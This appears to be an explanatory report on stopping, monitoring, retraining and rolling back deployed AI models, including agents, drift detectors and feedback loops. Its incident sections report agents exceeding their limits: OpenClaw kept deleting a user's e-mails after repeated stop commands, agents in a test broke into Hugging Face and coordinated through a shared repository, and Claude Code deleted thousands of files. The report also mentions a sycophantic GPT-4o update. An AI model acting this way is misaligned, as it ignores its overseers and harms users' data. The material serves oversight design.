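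It is easy to forget scheduled jobs when stopping a system. Willison (2026) noted in February that Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, skipped a scheduled task if its app was closed at the time, then ran the task when the user reopened the app. Closing the app to prevent a harmful task would therefore only have postponed it.

Staff may also have to cut communication between agents. In the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages through a shared software repository. Stopping them one at a time would have left those still running able to coordinate.

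Finally, staff should check from outside the system that it has stopped, for instance by asking the bank whether new debits are still arriving. The automatic shutdown that failed at OpenAI in September 2026 shows why they shouldn't assume a command has taken effect.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her e-mails to delete or archive. She told it to do nothing until she gave permission, but it began deleting e-mails. According to the messages that Willison (2026) describes, at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac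 Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

Yue says her large inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its record of the conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she had first tried the agent on a "toy" inbox and called her error a "rookie mistake". The toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so her test did not reveal the problem.

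The stop command had a separate weakness. According to OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026), version 2026.2.24 added more phrases that the program recognises as a command to stop, including "stop openclaw" and "please stop", with or without exclamation marks, and equivalents in several other languages. This suggests that the program had passed Yue's last message to the model as ordinary conversation. A later change makes the stop command skip messages already waiting in the queue (OpenClaw, 2026).

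Even a working stop button can be too slow. A TechRadar headline, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, describes an incident involving Claude Code. At that rate, about 466 files a second, a user who took ten seconds to notice and press stop would lose some 4,700 files. An automatic limit that halts the agent after 50 deletions without approval would act in about a tenth of a second. It would also interrupt legitimate bulk deletions, so the user needs a way to approve those in advance.

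Some harm builds up through a series of steps that each look reasonable. In one experiment that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That gives a person time to intervene if each step takes a minute, but only software can react fast enough if the agent takes several steps a second.

### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

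Yue's instruction to wait and her messages telling the agent to stop depended on the agent to interpret them. In guidance on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers build shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model reads, decides and acts. They cite advice on using OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which recommends running kill switches on a separate control plane, meaning management infrastructure that the agent can't tamper with.

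This can work because a model only produces requests, and ordinary software turns them into actions. Perez points out that staff can stop that software by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. The controls have to be separate even if nobody expects the agent to resist, because an agent with permission to edit its own server's settings might disable the stop by accident while repairing something else. The lender should run the gateway on a different server and give the agent no credentials for it.

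Attackers can still target the separate controls. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware called Triton, which was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

A system can also be set to stop by default, as when shop tills' copies of the loan model expire unless the tills contact the lender. The agent's credentials might likewise expire every five minutes unless a separate service renews them. However, a fault in the renewal service would then stop every healthy agent too.

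### Pausing instead of stopping

An overseer often needs only to change a system's behavior briefly. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) contrasts the emergency stop with an intervention, which temporarily changes an automated process and then lets it resume.

One of Herrmann's examples is a car that parks itself. If young children approach, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If it is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, she can briefly take over the steering, or tell the car to turn back farther from obstacles this time. In each case the system returns to normal after a set time or event, so she can't forget to switch it back. He thinks such interventions should be exceptional, and that an organisation whose staff constantly have to intervene should reconfigure or replace the system.

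The lender could similarly pause all debits for an hour, or take over one customer's case while the agent handles the rest. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM that also offers steps between doing nothing and killing the agent. It begins by limiting how often the agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent kill switch for critical cases.

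A stop that is costly to restart from gives people a reason not to use it. If p is the probability that a fault is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent and C is the cost of stopping and restarting, then stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose H is €40,000. If a full shutdown costs the lender €20,000, the employee should press the button only if she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that something is wrong. If a ten-minute pause costs €400, a chance above 1% is enough to justify pausing. She can investigate during the pause and shut the agent down if she confirms the fault.

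People may hesitate even when the rules require them to stop. Pilots should abandon an unstable approach and try again, but *The Law of Stop* reports that they do so only about 3% of the time. A second attempt takes more time and fuel, although the figure doesn't show that this is why they continue.

A system that resumes automatically after a fixed pause may restart while the danger remains. For example, a car that waits 30 seconds may start moving while a child is still behind it. The pause should instead end when the area is clear. After an emergency stop, the system should stay off until someone decides to restart it.

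### When several companies hold the switches

The lender's agent might use one company's model, run on another's servers and collect money through a bank. Each company can stop only its own part. Perez compares this with Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Containing it took a voluntary group of antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

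The lender can prepare by agreeing with each company on who will answer an urgent call, what they will switch off and how quickly. It should also rehearse the shutdown with the companies, since a contract doesn't show that the bank can cancel 10,000 debits in an hour.

Even a complete halt may be unsafe if nobody has planned for what happens afterward. Suppose the collection agent has promised some customers an extra month to pay, and the lender's billing software charges late fees unless the agent cancels them each night. Once the agent stops, the software starts charging these customers fees they were told they wouldn't have to pay. The lender needs a list of the agent's promises that staff can read without the agent, and a rule that suspends late fees whenever the agent is off.

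## Choosing between alerting, retraining and rollback when a model degrades

Most failing models don't need an emergency stop. Suppose the lender's model gradually approves more people who can't repay. Staff could alert an analyst and leave the model running, retrain it on recent loans, or roll it back. The right choice depends on the cause, and much of the evidence about the cause arrives late.

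### What monitoring can show, and when

The lender can check its inputs within minutes by using software to compare today's incomes and loan sizes with those in the training data. Measuring accuracy takes longer because the lender has to wait to see whether customers repay, a wait called the label delay. If a missed first payment marks a loan as bad, the delay is 30 days, and the accuracy figure on today's dashboard describes loans that are at least a month old.

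*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* therefore uses different cutoff dates for different calculations. Checks on inputs use data up to the present, while calculations that need outcomes stop at the "label frontier", the most recent point for which labels have arrived. Mixing up the two cutoffs can produce false alarms. If the lender records a bad loan after one missed payment but a good loan only after the last instalment, nearly all the recent loans with a recorded outcome will be bad. The lender should wait the same length of time before counting any loan.

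### Drift, corruption and faulty releases

Several different problems can make a model less accurate, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | Example | Inputs | Errors, once outcomes arrive | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real drift | In a recession, people with the same income repay less often | May look normal | Rise | Retrain on loans made since the change |
| Change in inputs alone | The lender opens in Switzerland | Change | May stay the same | Alert an analyst, and retrain only if accuracy falls |
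| Data corruption | A supplier sends annual incomes in the monthly field | Often change | Usually rise | Block the source and repair the data |
| Faulty release | A new version contains a bug | Look normal | Rise after the release | Roll back |

Many drift detectors use only a list of right and wrong predictions. A recession and a data supplier's error that inflates applicants' incomes can produce the same list and trigger the same alarm. Retraining helps in the recession, but after the supplier's error it would fit the model to inflated incomes, and the model would then misjudge applicants once the supplier corrected its files.

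Checking the inputs as well helps, but input changes are not a reliable guide to whether performance has declined. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined 590,000 payment records from a fraud-detection dataset and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted over time. The model's performance showed no consistent decline, so retraining whenever a feature changed would have achieved little. Input checks can also miss harmful changes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested a deliberately subtle corruption that raised the error rate by 4.1 percentage points, and the input check caught only 0.5% of the corrupted records.

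### How a drift detector works

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, is a widely used detector. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. As results arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares their error rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, it reports drift and discards the older part. In the original version, the difference has to exceed

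√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where m = n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets the false-alarm risk the operator accepts. With δ = 0.002 and two equal parts, the difference needed to trigger the detector is 12.3 percentage points if each part has 1,000 results, 4.2 points with 10,000 and 1.4 points with 100,000.

Small changes therefore take longer to detect. Accepting more false alarms by raising δ to 0.05 shortens the wait only modestly, cutting the number of new results needed to detect a 4.2-point rise from 10,000 to about 8,000. Even if the lender approves only half of its applicants, it makes 10,000 loans in under seven minutes, so nearly all of its delay comes from the 30-day wait for outcomes. A hospital that checks 50 scans a day would need 200 days to collect 10,000 results.

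A simpler detector raises an alarm when the recent error rate passes a fixed threshold. In Dasari's main experiment, the normal error rate was 23.8% and the threshold was 27%, measured over 200 predictions. In a sample that small, chance moves the error rate by about three points in either direction, so false alarms are common. This detector used 66–77% of its limited number of retrains before the drift began. ADWIN retrained too little when drift was gradual, using only 30% of its retrains.

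In Dasari's simulation, retraining on a fixed schedule did better than relying on either of two drift detectors when drift was abrupt or gradual. After abrupt drift, the scheduled model was right 70% of the time, compared with about 61–62% for the models that relied on detectors. Scheduled retraining also did better on real loan data from LendingClub, an American lender. The detectors did slightly better only when old conditions kept returning, and the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation supplied every label immediately, and Dasari expects label delay to make detectors do worse.

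Scheduled retraining also has weaknesses. It goes ahead even when the data is corrupted, and a retrain can come due before engineers have released the previous model. When training and release took 520 time steps and retraining was scheduled every 500, half of the planned retrains never happened.

Dasari found that the choice of policy made no practical difference for a simple model that adjusted itself after every record. But such a model is harder to control, because a bad record affects it immediately and nobody can approve each new version.

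### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback framework

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* proposes a set of rules, abbreviated RAR, for choosing among the three responses. RAR retrains only if three conditions, or gates, are met:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of the planned training window. The window starts at the estimated beginning of the drift, so the new model learns only from the new conditions.
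3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. The reference period ends 200 records before the estimated beginning of the drift, because detectors react late and the records just before that point may already reflect it.

If the detector has raised an alarm but another gate fails, RAR sends an alert and keeps the model in service. Even without a drift alarm, it sends an alert if accuracy slips or the inputs look doubtful. Each alert temporarily makes monitoring stricter. If the missing labels arrive while the alarm is still active, RAR checks the gates again and may retrain.

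The value of an alert depends on the person who receives it. At the Fermilab particle accelerator, conditions often drift beyond the range that an automatic controller can handle. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* describes how an expert then has to come to the control room, measure the beam and work out new settings. Many organisations have no such routine. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, quotes a workshop participant who found it unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. The lender should give each alert an owner, a deadline and a default action. For example, if nobody responds within four hours, the software could send all loans above €1,000 to the fallback.

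After retraining, RAR tests the new model in a two-stage canary release. At first the new model handles 20% of requests, until 300 of them have labels. It then handles all requests until 600 more have labels, while the old model scores the same requests in the background. The comparison uses only the requests that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the new model alone was right b times and the old one alone c times, RAR promotes the new model when

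(b − c) / √(b + c) ≥ 1

With 34 such wins against 26, the result is 1.03 and the new model stays, but with 33 against 27 it is 0.77 and the old model is restored. This test is lenient, since a new model no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

RAR rolls back during the canary mainly when the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, the incoming data is corrupt, or the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. A rollback for corruption leads to a hard hold, which forbids retraining until 200 records in a row look clean or a time limit expires. A rollback for poor accuracy leads to a shorter, soft hold, which RAR can end early if the old model's accuracy collapses, enough labels are available and the data is clean.

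These checks take time because RAR has to wait for labels before it trains the new model and again in each canary stage. For the lender, that means three 30-day waits, so at least 90 days would pass between the start of the drift and the promotion of a new model. RAR also has no rule for rolling back after promotion, so the lender would need a separate one for faults that appear later.

### Counting the costs

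The researchers score each policy by its net utility:

U = correct predictions − C_r × retrains − C_a × alerts − C_b × rollbacks

The ratio ρ is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of a wrong prediction. A rollback costs 20% as much as a retrain, and an alert costs 5% as much. If ρ is 100, a retrain costs as much as 100 wrong predictions, a rollback as much as 20 and an alert as much as five.

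Suppose three policies each handle the same 10,000 loans. Doing nothing gives 8,600 correct predictions. Retraining at every alarm gives 9,150 and takes six retrains. The third policy, RAR, gives 9,000 and takes two retrains, six alerts and one rollback, which together cost as much as 2.5 retrains.

| Cost of a retrain (ρ) | Do nothing | Retrain at every alarm | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,600 | 9,144 | 8,997.5 |
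| 100 | 8,600 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| 200 | 8,600 | 7,950 | 8,500 |

It makes sense to retrain at every alarm when retraining takes few resources, and to do nothing when it takes a great many. In this example, RAR is best when ρ is between about 43 and 160.

### How the framework performed

The researchers tested RAR on 13 time-ordered data streams. Eight were unaltered real streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensor readings, and five were real streams with drift or corruption added at known points. They compared RAR with six baselines: doing nothing, sending alerts only, retraining on a schedule, retraining at every alarm, retraining at every alarm with a canary, and retraining only when the expected gain exceeded the cost.

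They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs, but only their own records show this because they didn't keep the plan under version control. They mainly predicted that RAR would beat the simpler policies in every case, but it didn't. With ρ at 1, retraining on a schedule or at every alarm had or tied for the highest score on every stream.

RAR did better when retraining cost more. On four streams, it beat three baselines at once (doing nothing, retraining on a schedule and retraining at every alarm) over some range of ρ. The ranges started between 41 and 237 and ended between 961 and 1,984. Three of the four streams contained planted drift. The comparison left out a stronger baseline, the policy that weighs gain against cost. Even with ρ at 1,000, that policy clearly beat RAR on seven streams and lost on five.

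An organisation can estimate its own ρ. If a wrong prediction costs a lender €400 and a retrain costs €4,000, including evaluation and approval, ρ is 10. That is well below all four ranges, so the lender should probably retrain often. If an external review brought the cost of each retrain to €100,000, ρ would be 250, which is within all four. But the ranges come from other kinds of data, so the lender would have to repeat the test on its own loans.

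RAR also needs time between changes. With the test's label delay of 800 records, one full cycle from the start of drift to promotion took about 6,400 records. RAR did better than a policy of retraining at every alarm on an insect-sensor stream where changes were at least 25,000 records apart. On four streams that changed too quickly or continuously for a full cycle, it did worse than that policy on three and was indistinguishable from it on one.

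### What the results mean for rollback

In a follow-up test, the researchers removed the canary from RAR, which also removed rollback because RAR rolls back only during a canary. With ρ at 1, this raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams and lowered it on one. On the remaining stream, poker hands with no known drift, RAR never retrained, so removing the canary had no effect.

The canary's main drawback was that it rejected useful models. When the researchers added a canary to retraining at every alarm, it caused about 57 rollbacks per run on a stream of forest data, and overall accuracy fell. A test on 600 labelled records can reliably detect only differences of about two to three percentage points or more, so it will often miss a smaller improvement. The old model also keeps making its mistakes while the test runs.

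Rollback suits faults that come from a release. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, but the earlier version was still sound. When the world has changed, rolling back restores a model trained for conditions that no longer exist. Most of the test streams contained changes in the world, so these results don't show that keeping old versions is a waste.

RAR also did badly on corrupted data, where rollback should have been more useful. In 22 of 30 runs on the stream with subtle corruption, it rolled back a poor model after the corruption began. It still scored about 25,800 points lower than a policy of retraining at every alarm, on a stream of about 539,000 flights. The researchers attribute this to RAR's smaller training sets and a learning algorithm that handled flight numbers poorly. The test design may also have contributed, because the corruption lasted until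 the end of the stream and models that had adapted to it never had to handle repaired data.

The evidence for using separate holds is limited. On the stream meant to test them, neither RAR nor a version with a single fixed hold was locked when the real drift arrived. The researchers then built another stream to trigger the mechanism. In all 30 runs on that stream, the single hold blocked retraining when the drift arrived, while RAR's hard hold had already ended. This shows that the design can help, but not how often it would.

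### What the score leaves out

Net utility counts every wrong prediction equally, so it can't show whether a canary prevents rare disasters. Suppose using a canary means the lender gets 5,000 fewer correct predictions a year, worth €10 each on average, but would stop a faulty model that could lose €10 million. The canary is worth its €50,000 annual cost if the chance of such a model is above 0.5% a year. At that rate, a 30-year trial would have only a 14% chance of including one. The 30 runs in the RAR test provide even less evidence about rare events, because they replayed the same data and varied only which requests went to the new model.

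A rollback might also raise overall accuracy while restoring a model that the lender had replaced because it treated younger applicants unfairly. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* warns of this risk and recommends keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) cites research showing that a model's behaviour towards subgroups can change over time and needs continuous monitoring.

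The formula also omits the update opacity that Ferrario and Hatherley describe, which makes even an otherwise harmless unnecessary retrain a burden on users. In 30 runs on one stream with planted drift, RAR retrained 60 times before the drift, while a policy of retraining at every alarm did so 510 times. Some of those retrains may have been useful, since the original data also changed. But doctors who rely on a model might accept slightly lower accuracy in return for far fewer changes.

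### Paying for a few labels

Sometimes an organisation can buy labels instead of waiting for them. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that obtains correct labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system first hands cases to people and then schedules a rollback or retraining.

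For a single check with 95% confidence, a simple upper bound is

error rate in the sample + √(1.5 / number of labels)

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 20% and the sample has a 12% error rate. With 100 labels, the upper bound on the model's true error rate is 24%, so people take over. With 400 labels, the bound is 18%, so the model continues. A system that checks repeatedly needs a somewhat wider margin, and the guarantee holds only if the sample is random.

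In a test on tissue images from several hospitals, sending alarms without acting on them led to 46 violations of the safety limit, and retraining on a schedule led to nine. Lamaakal and colleagues' system had none, at about 60% of the cost of scheduled retraining, assuming that each retrain cost as much as 240 labels. The method suits tissue images because a pathologist can label one right away. A lender can't get the outcome of a loan that isn't due for a month, and it would need many loan officers to take over from the model.

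### Monitoring language models and agents

A language model's answers often never get labels. If a customer asks the lender's chatbot whether to postpone a payment, several answers may be acceptable, and nobody will later record which was right. Because the chatbot's output is partly random, a single changed answer isn't evidence of drift. RAR's second gate would stay closed unless the lender paid people to judge the answers.

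*AI Application Operations* suggests measuring how often the system completes a task, whether its citations are faithful to their sources, and when it refuses a request. Each measure needs context. For example, a rise in refusals might mean that the model has become too cautious or that more people are asking for help with fraud.

People can't read millions of conversations, so many companies use another language model as a judge. The share of answers it flags is not the true failure rate, because it misses some failures and flags some good answers. If it catches a share d of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good answers, then

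true failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge flags 80% of bad answers (d) and 3% of good ones (f). When 2% of answers are bad, it flags 4.5% of all answers. When failures double to 4%, it flags 6.1%, so the dashboard shows a rise of only about a third. If failures stay at 2% but an update to the judge raises f to 5%, the judge flags 6.5%. The lender should therefore pin the judge's version and have people regularly label a random sample of answers to measure d and f again.

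User reports can reveal problems that tests miss, as they did with the faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025. But they come only from people who noticed a problem and reported it. A user who receives a confident false answer may be satisfied with it, and users may give flattering answers higher ratings.

Privacy limits monitoring. Rao and colleagues, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, note that logs may contain personal data and that promises to business customers may prevent a provider from sharing them. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the company that deploys it shares this information. Employees who use AI tools through personal accounts are even harder to monitor.

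The best evidence that an agent is degrading is often the result of its actions. The lender can check the debits its collection agent reports against the bank's records, which provides a reliable label within a day. It should also record changes to the agent's tools, because an agent can start failing when a website changes its layout, even if the model is the same. Retraining the model wouldn't be a sensible first response to that kind of failure.

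Customers of an outside provider usually can't retrain the full model, but they often have simpler options. If the chatbot quotes an old interest rate, the lender can correct the document the chatbot consults. If the agent misuses a tool, the lender can withdraw its access while someone investigates. If the provider's new version is at fault, the lender can return to the old one, as long as the provider still offers it.

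## Breaking feedback loops

Engineers usually retrain a model on recent data when the world changes, but this can backfire when the model itself has changed the data. The lender's newest repayment records come only from people its model approved, so a retrained model learns from customers the old model selected. Engineers call this a feedback loop, meaning that a system's outputs shape the data later used to train or judge it.

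### How outputs return as data

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for the cases a decision-maker selected, as with the lender's loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how badly retraining on such data can go. All the applicants in the example would repay, 90% of them belong to one group and 10% to another, and the model has a single weight. If the weight is zero, the model treats the groups alike and everyone gets a loan, but if it has any positive value, the lender approves only the smaller group.

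If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, retraining would set the weight to zero. But a lender that starts with a positive weight sees only the small group's repayments, which are all good, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The lender then refuses 90% of its good customers, but its records contain no bad loans approved by the model. Tests on past customers also leave out the applicants the lender refused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a credit model's accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

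Recommendations influence the clicks that a recommender system later learns from. A video site gives the best positions to the videos it expects people to watch, and people watch them partly because of their position. User ratings of a model's responses can become a reward in training, as they did in the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Developers also pick up text written by language models when they collect new training data from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

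### When retraining settles down

Some loops settle by themselves, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a model predicts a default rate of x for some group of borrowers. Without the model's influence, the rate would be a, and each predicted percentage point adds k points through higher interest. Retraining on the results gives a new prediction

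x′ = a + kx

The table starts from a prediction of 4%, with a also at 4%.

| Number of retrains | Prediction if k = 0.5 | Prediction if k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 6% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 7% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 18.6% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 74.1% |

When k is 0.5, the prediction settles at 2a, or 8%. When k is 1.1, the predicted rate grows without bound, though a real default rate can't exceed 100%.

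The general theorem replaces k with three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's weights change by a given distance. Strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change. If G(θ) is the model that results from retraining on the data that model θ produced, then for any two models

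distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′

If ε is smaller than γ/β, each retrain brings the two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges on a single stable model. For the loan example with squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is k, so retraining converges if k is below 1.

A stable model can still do harm. In the example, the 8% prediction is exactly right, so a dashboard would show nothing wrong, but the prediction causes half of the defaults. Minimising the model's error doesn't solve this either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If the coin would come up heads 60% of the time without any influence, and the prediction adds a quarter of its distance from 50%, the stable prediction is about 63%. The prediction with the smallest error is 70%, because the model can reduce its error by making the outcome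 more predictable.

The theorem's conditions often fail in practice. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that when people use a cut-off to make decisions, a tiny change in a score can cause a sudden jump in outcomes. In that case no finite ε exists, and retraining may alternate between two models forever. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of models can always be stable, however the predictions affect the data. But the organisation must deploy more models to find such a mixture as the number of weights grows, which is a problem for a company that can release only a few dozen models a year.

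Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. He adds a penalty δ that shrinks predictions, which changes the recursion to x′ = (a + kx)/(1 + δ). With k at 1.1 and δ at 0.5, the loan prediction settles at 10% instead of growing. The real default rate is then 15%, so the prediction is too low, but the model still ranks groups correctly if k is the same for all of them. A correct ranking is enough for ordering videos, but setting interest rates also requires accurate default rates.

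Hardt also shows how to measure the loop. In the k = 0.5 column, the first retrain raises the prediction by two points and the second by one. Dividing the second change by the first gives k, so the lender could learn from two retrains whether the loop will settle. The method fails if a recession or another outside cause changes the default rate in the meantime.

### The runaway loop in predictive policing

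Hardt's results require every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. Predictive policing can violate this condition, because police discover crimes mainly where the software sends them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour stands for recorded crimes in one of two districts. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

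When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck, so it doesn't reflect that the districts are alike. When an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the system eventually sends every patrol to the second. This shift can be extremely slow, since the urn would have to grow to tens of billions of times its starting size to move from an even split to 90:10. A system that discards old records shifts much faster, because each new crime changes the proportions more.

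Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. The first district should get 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model eventually sent every patrol there. Including crimes that residents report can reduce the problem, since those reports don't depend on where the police are. If reported crimes and crimes discovered by police count equally and both reflect the true rates, the paper's formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols, which is much closer but still too high.

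The correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If police go to district A 90% of the time and district B 10% of the time, the software drops 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, each district then contributes 9% of its possible records (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B). In simulations, the corrected urn approached the true proportions. PredPol, a commercial policing program, also came close with its inputs filtered this way, though its predictions stayed noisy.

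The correction uses only 18% of discovered crimes at a 90:10 split, and about 2% at 99:1. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop people more readily in one district, the corrected data will still reflect that habit.

### The dispute over model collapse

A language model trained on another model's output can also lose information about rare text, because that output may leave it out. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, the successor can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on the successor's output.

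*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) brought wide attention to this kind of decline, called model collapse. In many early experiments, researchers discarded all the old data after each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) tested whether keeping it helps. The researchers trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new set, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on test data rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the original stories and added the new ones.

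Keeping the original data worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their analysis, as little as 1% synthetic data in a training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows. This is compatible with the experiment with stories, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues studied whether more data still helps. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that with the method of keeping everything, a model can stop getting worse and still be worse than one trained only on human text.

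Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, because existing internet data remains available after each training run and developers are getting better at filtering data. But they expect models to lose some rare data, which could disproportionately harm minorities. Schaeffer also co-wrote the study that used children's stories, so the two papers aren't independent.

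Researchers still disagree over how to define model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. This standard is stricter than requiring only that a model not decline endlessly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable.

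Hardt calculates that if 90% of each new training set comes from the previous model and 10% is fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per generation, leaving 35% of it after ten. The gap shrinks far more slowly if developers also keep all the old synthetic text. With 10% fresh text in each addition, halving the gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. These results assume that each model learns its training data perfectly, so they leave out the sampling errors that make rare phrases disappear and don't show how much rare knowledge future models will lose.

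An overseer should keep an unchanged copy of the original data, except for any records that people have a right to have erased. Storing this copy is cheap compared with training a model.

### Freezing automatic retraining

The quickest way to interrupt a feedback loop is to switch off the schedule or trigger that starts retraining. An engineer can do this in minutes, and it leaves the deployed model unchanged.

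A freeze stops the loop from growing but doesn't remove the model's influence. If the lender in the k = 1.1 example freezes the model after two retrains, the prediction stays at 13.2% and the default rate at 18.6%, although only 4% would default without the model. The frozen model also becomes outdated when outside conditions change, so the freeze needs an end date or a condition for lifting it.

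Some feedback loops continue without retraining. If one of the model's inputs is the number of times a lender has refused the applicant, each refusal lowers that person's next score. To break these loops, the engineer also has to freeze or remove such inputs.

### Holding out a group

A holdout group is a set of people or cases that the model doesn't affect. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients at high risk of a complication, and doctors treat them successfully. A model retrained on the results would predict a low risk for similar patients, and doctors might stop treating them. If the hospital calculates no score for a random group of patients, that group's records show what happens under ordinary care, and engineers can train the next model on them.

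Patients in the holdout group lose whatever benefit the score provides. A smaller group limits this harm but makes the new model less reliable for everyone else. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) analyses this trade-off and recommends erring towards a larger group, because total harm rises at most linearly as the group grows past the best size but can rise faster as it shrinks below it. The paper also advises planning how to update a model before deploying it. A hospital that scored every patient from the first day has no unaffected records to use for the update.

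Mixing the holdout data with the rest may not be enough to correct the prediction. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining settles more easily when the model causes only part of the change in the data. If a fifth of the lender's training data came from borrowers whose interest rate didn't depend on the model, k would fall from 1.1 to 0.88. The prediction would stop growing, but only at 33%, whereas training on the holdout group alone would give the correct 4%.

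It can also be hard to keep the group separate. A social media user without a recommendation algorithm still sees posts that friends found through it. The lender still needs some way to decide who in the group gets a loan without the model, and if a strict fixed rule refuses most of them, their outcomes will be missing too.

### Randomising some decisions

The lender can learn about people it would refuse by approving a few of them at random. Suppose about 30% of refused applicants would default, and the lender wants to measure this to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. It needs

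1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03² ≈ 900 loans

About 270 of these borrowers will default. The lender loses €400 on each default, or €108,000 before subtracting its profit on the other 630 borrowers. It gets the results after the usual 30-day wait and has to repeat the experiment as its customers change.

The borrowers who default may suffer more than the lender, and future applicants get most of the benefit. The lender could limit the harm by randomly approving only small loans for people just above the cut-off, and by charging no late fees. But the lender then learns little about people far above the cut-off, and borrowers who know there are no late fees may repay less often than ordinary customers would.

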